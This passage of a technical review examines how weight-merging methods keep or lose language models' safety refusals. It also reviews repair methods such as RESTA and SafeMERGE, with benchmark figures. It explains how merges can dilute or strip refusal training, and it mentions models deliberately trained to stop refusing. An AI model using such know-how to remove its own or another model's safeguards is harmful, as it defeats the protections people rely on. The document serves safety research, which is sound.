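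The likely reason is that the task vector for refusal was four to five times as large as the one for rating in every layer. An equal merge halves both, so the refusal vector is still much larger. The vectors were also almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so adding one did little to cancel the other.

The refusing model had been trained on about 262,000 examples, compared with 9,000 for the rating model. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the experiment with 9,000 examples for each, which made the refusal vector smaller. The new refusing model refused 77.0% of adversarial prompts, and averaging it with the rating model reduced this to 58.8%. This fits the explanation based on vector size, but the new refusing model also refused less often than the original before merging, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

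The 0.8% figure also needs some care because the rating model had learned to answer with a grade. Many of its "failures to refuse" may have been harm ratings rather than help with a harmful request. It was a different kind of unsafe parent model from MAmmoTH or OpenBioLLM, and merging with a model that readily gives harmful answers could do more damage.

The person doing the merge can also give the safer model a larger share. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) describes linear merges of a safety-trained model with a general-purpose one. The merges became safer as the safety model's share grew, but their general performance fell somewhat. A merge with a safety share of only 0.3 outperformed a single model trained on a data mixture containing 15% safety examples.

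### Blending a model with its own base

Sometimes the less safe parent is the model's own base. Developers may try this because training a model to follow instructions and behave safely often makes it worse at other things, a loss known as the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared several remedies and found that averaging the weights from before and after preference training gave the best trade-off.

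Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, studied overconfidence, another part of this tax. On a difficult multiple-choice exam, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the base version of Gemma-3-12B and 0.53 for the instruction-tuned version. An equal blend of the two had a gap of 0.27 and answered 44.1% of the questions correctly, more than the base model (42.4%) or the instruction-tuned one (39.8%).

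They then checked what blending did to safety in this model and in Qwen-2.5-7B. They used ToxiGen, a test of toxicity on which higher scores are safer, and WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm:

| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma: ToxiGen | Gemma: WMDP | Qwen: ToxiGen | Qwen: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
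| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Most of the damage came from the first 10% of base weights, which lowered Gemma's ToxiGen score by 28 points. The same share hardly affected its instruction-following score, which went from 77.1% to 76.2%. Hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat on WMDP, which measures only knowledge. This is little evidence about safety training, because a model can know the answer to a dangerous question and still refuse to give it.

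ToxiGen doesn't measure refusals either, and refusals may hold up better. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) blended Llama-2-7B with its chat version in small steps and tested each blend on 80 harmful requests. Blends close to the chat model were as safe as the chat model. The base model sometimes repeated its safety instructions instead of answering, and the scoring, which looked for refusal phrases, wrongly counted this as a refusal.

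If safety were spread evenly through the weights, one might expect it to fade steadily, but neither result looks like that. Safety could still be spread evenly, because replies can change abruptly even if the tendency to refuse weakens gradually.

### Is the base model a "safety floor"?

Hu and colleagues argue that a blend of a base model and its instruction-tuned version is always at least as safe as the base model alone, which they call a "safety floor." They conclude that if the base model's weights are already public, publishing the blend adds no new risk.

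The paper's own figures don't quite support the claim that the base model's score is a floor for the blends. All nine Qwen blends scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the base model's 60.3, though the differences are small and may not matter in practice.

The three-model merge by Hammoud and colleagues is a more serious problem for the general idea, because at 49.1% safe it was far below its least safe parent. The seven-model merge was also less safe than all of its parents. Neither merge blended a model with its own base, so they don't directly refute the claim, but they show that a merge can be less safe than its least safe parent. The equal Gemma blend was more accurate on the exam than both of its parents. If a blend can be better than both parents on one measure, there is no obvious reason it couldn't be worse than both on another.

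The argument also leaves out how capable each model is. A base model rarely refuses, but it is bad at following instructions, which makes it less useful to someone with harmful aims. The base version of Gemma scored 19.4% for instruction-following and 16.3% on hard maths problems. The equal blend scored 47.5% and 43.0%, with a ToxiGen score no better than the base model's. The blend could therefore be more useful for causing harm, even if both models refused harmful requests equally often.

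The argument is stronger as a point about access, because anyone who can download both models can merge them. Publishing the merged model gives a determined person little that is new. The argument is less reassuring for a company that wants to offer the merged model to customers, and Hu and colleagues themselves advise thorough safety testing before anyone does that.

### Merging models with the same aligned ancestor

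As the medical example suggested, the risk should be lower when every parent is a fine-tuned version of the same aligned model. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested merges of this kind for six different chat models and found that they answered 0.0% of plain harmful requests. The merged model still needs its own safety test, because *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that parents that each pass safety tests can produce an unsafe model.

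## Why do some merging methods keep refusals and others lose them?

Many merges combine several specialist models, only one of which was trained to refuse. Plain averaging divides the weight change from that model's safety training by the number of models, while other methods can keep it at full strength. Whether they do depends on the size of that change and on how training changed the same weights in the other models, so the choice of method alone doesn't reliably predict the result.

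### How TIES works

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, set out to reduce interference, which happens when the changes from different models weaken one another. Their method takes the task vectors of several models fine-tuned from the same starting model and combines them in three steps:

1. **Trim.** Keep the largest changes in each task vector, by default the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
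2. **Choose a sign.** At each weight, add up the remaining changes. A positive total means the merge will raise the weight, and a negative total means it will lower it.
3. **Average those that agree.** Take the mean of the changes with the chosen sign, ignoring zeros and changes with the opposite sign.

The method then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the starting weights. Trimming barely reduces performance because most small changes have little effect. Yadav and colleagues found that, across eleven tasks, models with only the largest 20% of their changes performed about as well as models with all of them.

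Suppose we merge a safety specialist with four others, and trimming removes changes of 0.01 but keeps larger ones:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety specialist's change | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Other four specialists' changes | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.06, −0.05, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Plain average | 0.02 | −0.002 | 0.002 |
| TIES with λ = 1 | 0.10 | −0.055 | 0 |

At the first weight, averaging shrinks the safety change to a fifth of its size because it includes the four zeros. TIES leaves the zeros out, so the change stays at 0.10. Task arithmetic with λ = 1 would also keep 0.10 here, but it overshoots where the specialists agree. If all five raised a weight by 0.10, task arithmetic would raise it by 0.50 and TIES by 0.10.

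The other two weights show how TIES can lose safety. At the second, the smaller changes from two specialists together override the safety specialist's change, and the weight moves further in the wrong direction than it would under averaging. At the third, trimming deletes a small safety change. TIES uses only the size and sign of each change, unlike newer methods that try to identify and protect the layers or neurons that matter for safety.

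### How DARE works

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE ("drop and rescale"). DARE sets a random share *p* of the changes in a task vector to zero and divides the rest by 1 − *p*. With *p* = 0.9, a change of 0.10 has a 90% chance of becoming 0 and a 10% chance of becoming 1.0, so its expected value is still 0.10.

This can work because each output of a weight matrix is a sum over many weights. Suppose 1,000 changes each add 0.001 to an output, for a total of 1. After DARE drops 90% of them, about 100 remain, each scaled up to add 0.01, so the total is still close to 1, typically off by about 0.1. If the same effect came from only ten changes, DARE would have a 35% chance of dropping all ten. DARE is therefore riskier for a behaviour that depends on very few weights.

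Yu and colleagues used DARE to remove 90% of the weight changes from models fine-tuned for maths, coding and following instructions, and up to 99% in a model with 70 billion weights, without much loss of performance. They didn't test refusals. DARE also needs the changes to be small. Fine-tuning usually moved weights by less than 0.002 (the 0.10 above is only to make the arithmetic easy), but further training on large amounts of text moved them by around 0.03, and DARE then failed.

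DARE doesn't prevent dilution by itself. If we average the five task vectors afterwards, the safety change at the first weight is still 0.02 on average. DARE-TIES drops changes at random instead of trimming them, then chooses signs and averages as TIES does.

### Five specialists and five merging methods

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler found large differences in refusals between merging methods. At each of three Qwen 3.5 sizes (0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights), they trained specialist models for maths, coding, instruction-following, multilingual questions and safety, using low-rank updates and up to 10,000 examples per subject.

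They saved each specialist at eight points in its training. The standard length is the point at which a specialist's error on held-out examples was lowest, and the eight points ran from a quarter of this length to five times it. They then merged the five specialists with each of five methods and measured refusals on HarmBench:

| Method | 0.8B: standard length | 0.8B: best length | 2B: standard length | 2B: best length | 4B: standard length | 4B: best length |
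|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 7.0% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Greedy soup | 6.0% | 9.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 9.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 30.5% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
| TIES | 20.0% | 24.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 53.5% | 68.5% |
| DARE-TIES | 19.0% | 23.5% | 37.5% | 45.5% | 53.5% | 61.5% |

Greedy soup adds specialists one at a time and keeps each only if it improves the merge's score on held-out questions.

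At 4B, the best refusal rate was 68.5% with TIES and 25.5% with plain averaging. Averaging did best at the standard training length, and TIES at three times that length. With both at the standard length, the gap was 28 points instead of 43. The published rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a test of 200 prompts. If so, sampling error alone could shift a rate near 50% by six or seven points.

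Kozodoi and colleagues recommend training specialists for two to five times the standard length before merging them with TIES or DARE-TIES. Their safety results only partly support this. At 2B, refusals under TIES fell from 36.0% at the standard length to 16.5% at three times that length. Under DARE-TIES, they rose to 45.5% at five times the standard length.

Dilution may be one reason averaging did worse than TIES, but it probably isn't the only one. If averaging had only diluted each specialist's changes, the merged model's maths score should have fallen between the starting model's and the maths specialist's. At 4B and the standard length, the starting model scored 61.6% and the maths specialist 78.0%, but the averaged model scored 45.6%. Averaging therefore seems to have damaged the model as well as diluting its new skills.

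Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that TIES and DARE-TIES preserve refusals because safety training makes a localized change to the weights. The refusal rates don't show that the change is localized, so they don't establish that safety is small and separable. In the worked example, TIES preserves the safety change because training the other specialists didn't change that weight. A safety change spread over millions of weights would survive in the same way if training the other specialists mostly changed different weights.

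### How much of the safety training survives?

A refusal rate of 68.5% could mean that the merge kept nearly all of the safety specialist's training or less than half of it. To tell, we need the refusal rates of the specialist and of the starting model:

share kept = (merged model − starting model) / (specialist − starting model)

Kozodoi and colleagues don't report how often the specialist or the starting model refused. If the specialist refused 70% of the requests, the TIES merge kept almost all of its refusals, but if the specialist refused 95% and the starting model already refused 50%, the merge kept only 41% of the improvement.

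Some of the refusals may well have come from the starting model. The 4B TIES merge refused 51.5% of requests when its specialists had a quarter of the standard training, and 53.5% when they had all of it. Either the safety specialist learned to refuse very early, or the Qwen model refused many of these requests before any specialist training.

*Orthogonal Model Merging* (2026) does include the scores needed for this calculation. It merges five specialists based on Llama-3.2-3B, a base model with 3 billion weights. They cover the same five subjects and come from He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*. The safety score averages four tests, one of which also checks for over-refusal:

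| | Safety score | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.4 | 0% |
| Safety specialist | 80.5 | 100% |
| Task arithmetic | 40.4 | 18% |
| TIES | 42.4 | 22% |
| TSV-M | 49.8 | 38% |

TSV-M reduces each task vector to its strongest low-rank patterns and makes the patterns from different models perpendicular before adding them. It did best here but still lost most of the improvement.

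Averages over several subjects can hide such a loss. The TIES merge kept only 22% of the safety improvement, but across all five subjects it scored 71% as high as the specialists did in their own fields. When He and colleagues report that the best merges of 2B and 3B base models recover up to about 80% of the specialists' performance, they use a similar average, which doesn't subtract what the base model could already do.

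TIES also had no consistent advantage on individual safety tests. *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026) reports separate results for a very similar set of Llama-3.2-3B models. The figures are rates of unsafe replies, so lower is better:

| | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Do Anything Now (jailbreaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 73.1% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| Safety specialist | 10.9% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 62.2% | 60.2% | 60.0% |
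| TIES | 62.8% | 50.6% | 66.7% |

TIES was about 10 points safer than task arithmetic on WildGuardTest, but nearly 7 points less safe on the jailbreaks. On HarmBench, the test that Kozodoi and colleagues used, the two methods were almost equally safe.

Even plain averaging can score almost as well as TIES on safety. The results in *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026) imply that five standard methods, including averaging, TIES and DARE-TIES, scored between 41.7% and 44.6% on safety when merging Llama-3.2-3B models. Averaging was less than two points behind TIES.

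Differences in how the specialists were trained may explain some of the disagreement with the Qwen results. He et al. adjusted all the weights and used about 348,000 safety examples, while Kozodoi et al. trained low-rank updates on up to 10,000. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters.

Whether refusals survive also depends on the other models in the merge. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for pairs of Llama-3.1-8B specialists merged with task arithmetic. The specialist that refused most often declined 81.6% of HarmBench requests by itself. The merged model declined 86.3% when the other specialist was the strongest coding model, and 54.1% when it was the strongest maths model. The coding and maths models refused at similar rates before merging (33.1% and 36.6%), so their own refusal rates don't explain the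 difference.

### Refusing harmful requests and judging harm

Refusal isn't the only safety behaviour that a merge can keep or lose. In the experiment by Choudhary and colleagues described earlier, equal merges of a model that refuses jailbreaks and one that grades harm on a four-level scale mostly kept the refusals and lost the grading. The table compares those merges with the repeat on matched data, in which both models had the same number of training examples:

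| | Original: jailbreaks refused | Original: correct grades | Matched data: jailbreaks refused | Matched data: correct grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before fine-tuning | 28.7% | 0.3% | 28.7% | 0.3% |
| Refusing model | 88.0% | 0.8% | 77.0% | 0.4% |
| Grading model | 0.8% | 77.0% | 0.8% | 77.0% |
| Plain averaging | 81.1% | 12.7% | 58.8% | 10.5% |
| TIES | 82.2% | 0.6% | 69.2% | 0.4% |
| DARE-TIES | 85.3% | 0.8% | 29.2% | 20.0% |

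SLERP gave nearly the same results as averaging both times.

The original result probably occurred because the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector. The two were very nearly perpendicular. If they were exactly perpendicular, with lengths of 1 and 0.25, their average would have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the refusal vector and only 0.24 with the grading vector, so the merged model would move almost entirely in the direction of refusal.

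TIES can make this imbalance worse. Its trimming step keeps the same proportion of each vector, but where their signs disagree, TIES keeps only the larger change. The refusing model had the larger change in 73.5% of these conflicts, which may be why TIES lost even the little grading ability that averaging kept.

The experiment with matched data only partly supports this explanation. The share of weights that safety training moved by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%, and refusals fell under every merging method. The change was greatest for DARE-TIES, which had kept the most refusals in the original experiment. With matched data, its merge refused 29.2% of jailbreaks, almost the same share as Gemma before fine-tuning, and graded harm better than any other merge.

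But grading didn't recover under the other methods. If vector size were the only cause, shrinking the refusal vector should have helped under averaging and TIES too. The new refusing model was also weaker before merging. As a cleaner test, Choudhary and colleagues suggest rescaling the original vectors to the same length and merging them again.

The researchers also searched for the smallest set of attention heads (the parallel units in an attention block) that each original model needed for its task. The grading model needed 76 of its 104 heads and the refusing model needed 63, so neither behaviour depended on just a few heads. The merged models still used between 49% and 65% of the heads needed for grading, but they could no longer grade reliably. A component that a merged model still uses may therefore not do the same job as before.

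The grading scores probably understate what the merged models can recognize. Random guessing among four grades would be right about 25% of the time, so a score of 0.6% suggests that the model rarely gave a usable grade. It may have refused to answer while still representing some prompts internally as more harmful than others. Merging clearly stopped the model from reliably reporting grades, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also removed the model's ability to judge harm.

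Losing the grades would be a serious failure for a company that merges a content-moderation model with a chatbot, even if the merged model refused every jailbreak. Blanket refusal also blocks harmless requests. In the original experiment, the DARE-TIES merge refused 27.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 7.1% for Gemma before fine-tuning. *When Skills Meet Safety* warns that a merged model may refuse everything because it has lost its abilities, so it recommends reporting capability next to every safety score.

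### Merging a mixed collection of public models

The advantage of TIES in the Qwen experiment seems to conflict with a large study of general ability. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four starting models, which had 3 to 8 billion weights. They merged 2 to 12 versions at a time with six methods and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

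Only task arithmetic reliably produced a noticeable improvement. It beat the starting model every time the merge included at least six models. Merging all 12 models raised accuracy by an average of 1.0 point with task arithmetic and 0.1 points with TIES, but lowered it by 2.4 points with TSV-M.

Part of the explanation is that Hitit and colleagues used different versions of these methods. Their task arithmetic divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of models, so with λ = 1 it is plain averaging. Their formula for TIES also divides by the number of models, including those whose changes it has discarded. They set λ to 0.1 for TIES because higher values reduced accuracy. In the worked example, the safety change of 0.10 would become 0.02 under their task arithmetic and 0.002 under their TIES.

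So dilution can help or hurt, depending on where the desired behaviour comes from. Averaging many unrelated changes keeps the merged model close to its starting point, which protects the abilities the starting model had. If the starting model refuses harmful requests, averaging should help to preserve those refusals too. But if only one specialist has learned to refuse, averaging weakens the change that produces refusals.

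Hitit and colleagues didn't test refusals, so their ranking of methods doesn't show which is safest. A safety test would have been useful, because each of the four collections included at least one model whose creators had deliberately removed its refusals. A merged model could score well on all 16 benchmarks and still have become less safe.

A near-zero cosine similarity is weak evidence that two models are compatible, because two changes can have opposite effects on behaviour without being opposites in the weights. Most pairs of task vectors in the study's collections were almost perpendicular. In the Llama-3.2-3B collection, even the safety specialist and the model without refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.000.

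These refusal results all come from models with at most 8 billion weights, and the experiment on grading harm used a model with only 1 billion. Larger models may lose less. He and colleagues found that merges of 8B and 9B base models consistently recovered over 90% of the specialists' average performance, compared with about 80% at best for the 2B and 3B models. In the Qwen experiment, refusal rates at the standard training length also rose with model size under every method. But we don't have the starting models' refusal rates, so we can't tell whether the larger merges preserved more of the safety training or whether their starting models simply refused more often.

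## Can lost safety be restored by adding weight differences?

Adding weight differences can often restore lost safety, at least on standard tests. Fine-tuning an aligned model for a new task tends to weaken its refusals, even when the training data is harmless. Several methods are meant to repair this by adding a weight difference intended to represent safety, without retraining the model. The resulting models usually refuse more harmful requests, but some lose skills or refuse more harmless requests, and a few have become less safe.

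### Safety vectors and RESTA

A safety vector is a task vector made by subtracting an unsafe model's weights from those of a similar aligned model. If the unsafe model is the base model, the vector also includes instruction-following. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, tried to avoid this with a method called RESTA. They trained a copy of the aligned model to stop refusing, then subtracted the copy's weights from the original's. The copy should keep most of its general ability, so the difference should mostly reflect safety.

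RESTA assumes that fine-tuning does two things to the aligned model. It adds a new skill, and it removes some amount λ of the safety vector. The repair adds back an amount γ:

fine-tuned model = aligned model + skill change − λ × safety vector

repaired model = fine-tuned model + γ × safety vector

In the earlier four-weight example, the aligned model's weights were 2.5, −1, 0.4 and 2, and its safety vector was 0.5, 0, 0.4 and −1. Suppose fine-tuning raises the second weight by 0.3 and reverses half of the safety change, which gives 2.25, −0.7, 0.2 and 2.5. Adding half of the safety vector gives 2.5, −0.7, 0.4 and 2, which restores the full safety change and keeps the new skill. In a real model, nobody knows λ, and the damage may not be an exact multiple of the safety vector.

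Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on five datasets, covering coding, maths, and instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English. They used both low-rank updates (a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning) and full fine-tuning, and set γ to 0.5 throughout. GPT-4 judged the replies. The table gives the average share of harmful replies on three existing sets of questions:

| | Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
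|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 18.6% | 9.2% |
| After RESTA | 5.1% | 1.5% |

The 5.1% result includes an extra step of applying DARE to the fine-tuning changes before adding the safety vector. Without that step, the figure is 6.2%.

The repair was less complete on CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions that the researchers wrote. It cut harmful replies from 33.6% to 12.2% for parameter-efficient fine-tuning and from 22.2% to 4.3% for full fine-tuning, compared with 2.2% for the original model. CatQA should have been the easiest test, because some of its questions were used to make the safety vector.

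Relative to the fine-tuned models' scores, task performance fell by an average of 2.4% in models with parameter-efficient fine-tuning and 0.5% in those with full fine-tuning. The average absolute loss was under one point. Later studies of RESTA found much larger losses.

### Blending the models from before and after fine-tuning

An even simpler repair doesn't need a safety vector. It averages the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from:

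blend = (1 − w) × aligned model + w × fine-tuned model = aligned model + w × fine-tuning change

The second form shows that blending only scales down the weight changes from fine-tuning. It shrinks the changes that added the new skill and those that damaged safety by the same proportion, so it helps only if refusals recover faster than the skill fades.

Adding weight differences often restores some of the lost safety. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of blending as a baseline in *SafeMERGE*. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen chat models on school maths problems (GSM8K) and on biomedical questions (PubMedQA), which gave eight fine-tuned models. Blending lowered the average share of harmful replies on the DirectHarm test from 23.2% to 14.1%. Accuracy on the new task fell by less than 1.5 points in six of the eight models. In the other two it fell by 8.1 and 11.3 points,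 about half of each model's gain from fine-tuning.

### MergeAlign

Blending needs an aligned ancestor to return to, and some specialist models don't have one because their makers trained them directly from a base model. MergeAlign, by Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, is meant for these. It takes the specialist's task vector (the domain vector) and the task vector of a general chat model trained from the same base (the alignment vector), and adds both at full strength:

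merged model = base model + domain vector + alignment vector

The base model plus the alignment vector is the chat model, so MergeAlign is equivalent to adding the specialist's training to an aligned model. It is also the same as RESTA with γ = 1 and the cruder safety vector, which also includes instruction-following.

Thakkar and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B specialists in medicine and finance, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the chat model. The merged models were as safe as the chat model and lost little of their specialist knowledge. For comparison, the researchers gave the medical specialist preference training with a method called ORPO:

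| Medical model | Medical score | Safe replies on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO, low-rank updates | 59.8 | 81.5% |
| ORPO, low-rank updates, different safety data | 60.3 | 86.1% |
| ORPO, all weights | 58.6 | 89.6% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7% |

The comparison gives MergeAlign an advantage, because its alignment vector reflects all of Meta's work on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while each ORPO run used a single public dataset. Anyone who can download both models has that advantage in practice too. Both of the study's safety tests count safe replies to harmful prompts, so they wouldn't show whether the merged model also refused harmless prompts.

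Merging the same models with SLERP produced a model that had similar domain scores but was about 10% less safe. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that changing all the parameters caused interference. A simpler explanation is that SLERP kept less of the alignment vector, only about half if it gave the two models equal shares, while MergeAlign kept all of it.

They also point out that each merged model was about equally far from its two parents, which they think might help explain the good trade-off. But MergeAlign's distance from the specialist is the length of the alignment vector, and its distance from the chat model is the length of the domain vector, so equal distances only mean that the two vectors are about equally long.

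With Qwen-2.5 models, MergeAlign made a coding specialist safer with little loss in performance, but it made a maths specialist less safe and worse at maths. Applying DARE first didn't solve the problem. Thakkar and colleagues think that mathematical reasoning may be especially sensitive to changes in the weights.

### SafeMERGE

RESTA, blending and MergeAlign treat every layer alike. SafeMERGE leaves most of the fine-tuned model alone and changes only the layers that seem to have drifted from safety. It works on low-rank updates and needs a second update, trained on refusals, to the same aligned model.

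For each layer, let V be the aligned model's weights minus the base model's weights, and let ΔW be the fine-tuning update. The test is:

ρ = cosine similarity of ΔW and (V Vᵀ / ‖V‖) ΔW

Here Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖V‖ is the overall size of V, which doesn't affect the cosine. Multiplying by V Vᵀ keeps mainly the part of the update that affects the same outputs as alignment training did. If ρ is below a threshold τ, SafeMERGE replaces the layer's update with a weighted average of the fine-tuned update and the safe one:

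new update = α × ΔW + (1 − α) × safe update

Thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best.

Suppose a layer has one input and two outputs, so that each update is a pair of numbers, and alignment training changed only the first output. An update of (4, 3) has ρ = 0.8 and an update of (3, 4) has ρ = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, SafeMERGE would leave the first update alone and change the second. But an update of (−4, −3) also has ρ = 0.8, although it pushes the first output in the opposite direction. The test can detect that fine-tuning mostly affected different outputs from alignment training, but it can't distinguish strengthening the safety change from undoing it, because reversing an update never changes ρ.

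SafeMERGE did well all the same. In this table, each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, followed by the share of harmful replies on DirectHarm:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | RESTA | Blending | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7% / 5.0% | 27.4% / 27.8% | 24.9% / 7.5% | 25.9% / 9.5% | 27.0% / 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% / 11.3% | 78.2% / 28.3% | 74.2% / 11.9% | 77.1% / 13.5% | 78.5% / 8.8% |
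| Qwen-2-7B | 58.4% / 18.2% | 70.1% / 25.3% | 60.7% / 18.8% | 69.3% / 17.4% | 72.9% / 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% / 14.2% | 77.0% / 22.1% | 56.3% / 18.3% | 65.7% / 17.7% | 78.4% / 10.1% |

Results on the biomedical questions were similar, except that RESTA made Llama-2 safer than SafeMERGE did (5.8% harmful replies, compared with 8.1%) but removed almost all of what the model had learned.

Three of the four SafeMERGE models in the table gave fewer harmful replies than the original chat model, so they did more than restore lost safety. The safe update came from extra training on refusals, and Djuhera and colleagues chose the least harmful of several candidates. Blending had neither advantage, so some of SafeMERGE's lead over it may come from the additional safety training rather than from choosing the right layers. A fairer comparison is with mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data,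 which also uses extra refusals. Over all eight fine-tuned models, that method averaged 12.0% harmful replies on DirectHarm, compared with 8.9% for SafeMERGE.

### Choosing which part of a vector to keep

Two other methods are even more selective. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) selects individual weights when combining a chat model with specialist models. It scores each weight by how strongly it affects the model's error on sample data for a task. It keeps the changes to weights that score highly in both the base model and the fine-tuned one, then discards the changes to any weight selected for two tasks.

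The results for a merge of three Llama-3-8B models (chat, maths and coding) were:

| | Harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | Maths accuracy (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 21.5% | 81.1% |
| Maths specialist | 42.0% | 79.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 32.0% | 13.1% |
| TIES | 41.3% | 53.0% |
| LED-Merging | 20.8% | 52.4% |

With Mistral-7B, LED-Merging produced a model that answered far fewer harmful requests than either parent but lost nearly all of the maths specialist's advantage on GSM8K. The merged model answered 16.0% of harmful requests, compared with 54.8% and 46.0% for its parents. Its GSM8K accuracy was 50.3%, almost the same as the chat model's 50.2% and about 25 points below the specialist's 75.4%.

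LSSF, by Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, selects directions instead of weights. It starts with a safety vector like RESTA's. It then runs harmful requests and their refusals through the aligned model, finds the strongest patterns in each layer's output, and keeps only the part of the safety vector that acts along those patterns. The number of patterns varies by layer. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two models to sort questions from Yahoo Answers by topic, and then tried to repair them:

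| | Qwen-2.5-7B: accuracy | Qwen-2.5-7B: AdvBench refusals | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: AdvBench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 68% | 20% | 63% | 4% |
| RESTA | 63% | 94% | 25% | 33% |
| LSSF | 68% | 100% | 64% | 100% |

RESTA almost worked on Qwen. On Llama it destroyed most of the new skill, and the model still answered two-thirds of the harmful requests.

### The problem of scale

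The reduction in task performance from RESTA ranges from less than a point, in the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, to 38 points on Llama-3.1. It averaged 8 points across the eight models in the SafeMERGE study. The studies used different models and safety vectors, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause of the variation. The two most similar studies both fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with low-rank updates. RESTA didn't reduce performance in one and reduced it by 2.4 points in the other.

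Choosing γ is part of the difficulty. If γ is too low, the model remains unsafe, and if it is too high, the weights move beyond where safety training left them. When Bhardwaj and colleagues varied γ for the model trained on Chinese instructions, safety kept rising and the task score held up until γ reached about 1. Fine-tuned models lose different amounts of safety, so the best γ for one may not suit another.

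The scale can't explain every failure. In *EnchTable*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that RESTA lowered the rate of unsafe replies from 80.2% to 2.0% in a coding model and from 47.1% to 4.2% in a maths model, but raised it from 8.3% to 23.3% in a medical model. RESTA's formula treats skill and safety as separate changes that can simply be added together, so adding more of the safety vector should only make a model safer. For the medical model, either that assumption was wrong or the vector contained something harmful. Wu and colleagues take the first view, arguing that safety interacts with a model's reasoning in ways that make it hard to isolate.

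### Over-refusal and untested attacks

A repaired model can also refuse too much. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 harmless instructions to five fine-tuned Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models before and after repair. SafeMERGE raised the share of instructions refused by 11 to 19 points, averaging 15.0. The researchers' own method, SPECTRA, raised it by 0.2 points on average. They had an interest in SPECTRA doing better, but their result doesn't contradict the SafeMERGE study, which measured general ability with exam questions and instruction-following tasks that seldom resemble anything a model would refuse.

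Published comparisons are also hard to combine because, as Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeTune*, researchers typically test a repair method on their own damaged model, with their own judge and their own versions of rival methods. *When Skills Meet Safety* adds that the studies of RESTA, SafeMERGE, LED-Merging and before-and-after blending used only fixed prompts and a narrow range of models or skills. None tested an attacker who adapts the prompts to the repaired model.

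### Merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Some researchers try to balance several alignment goals by training separate models to be helpful, honest and harmless, then merging them. This runs into the same imbalance as merging a refusing model with a grading model. *SPO* (2024) compares an equal merge of a helpful model and a harmless one with a model trained for the two goals in sequence. The harmless parent dominated the merge, so the sequentially trained model won 79.0% of comparisons on helpfulness but only 41.2% on safety.

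The effect of merging on safety also depends on how the parent models were trained. In the 2024 paper *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, which studied multilingual models, merging preference-trained models improved safety by 2.2% on average. Merging models that had received only supervised fine-tuning improved general performance by about 6%, but the merged models produced 4.6% more harmful text than a single model trained on mixed data.

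Yang, Jin and colleagues made a broader comparison in a different paper with the same main title, *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They tested 12 merging methods and three ways of mixing training data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found that merging generally balanced the three better than mixing data did. Their own method, RESM, splits each layer's task vectors into low-rank patterns, keeps a different number of them in each layer, and adjusts each model's influence according to its unusually large weight changes. RESM improved on earlier merging methods by 1–3% and on data mixing by 2–5%. They also found that noise from the preference data builds up as more models are merged, which limits how far this approach can be extended.

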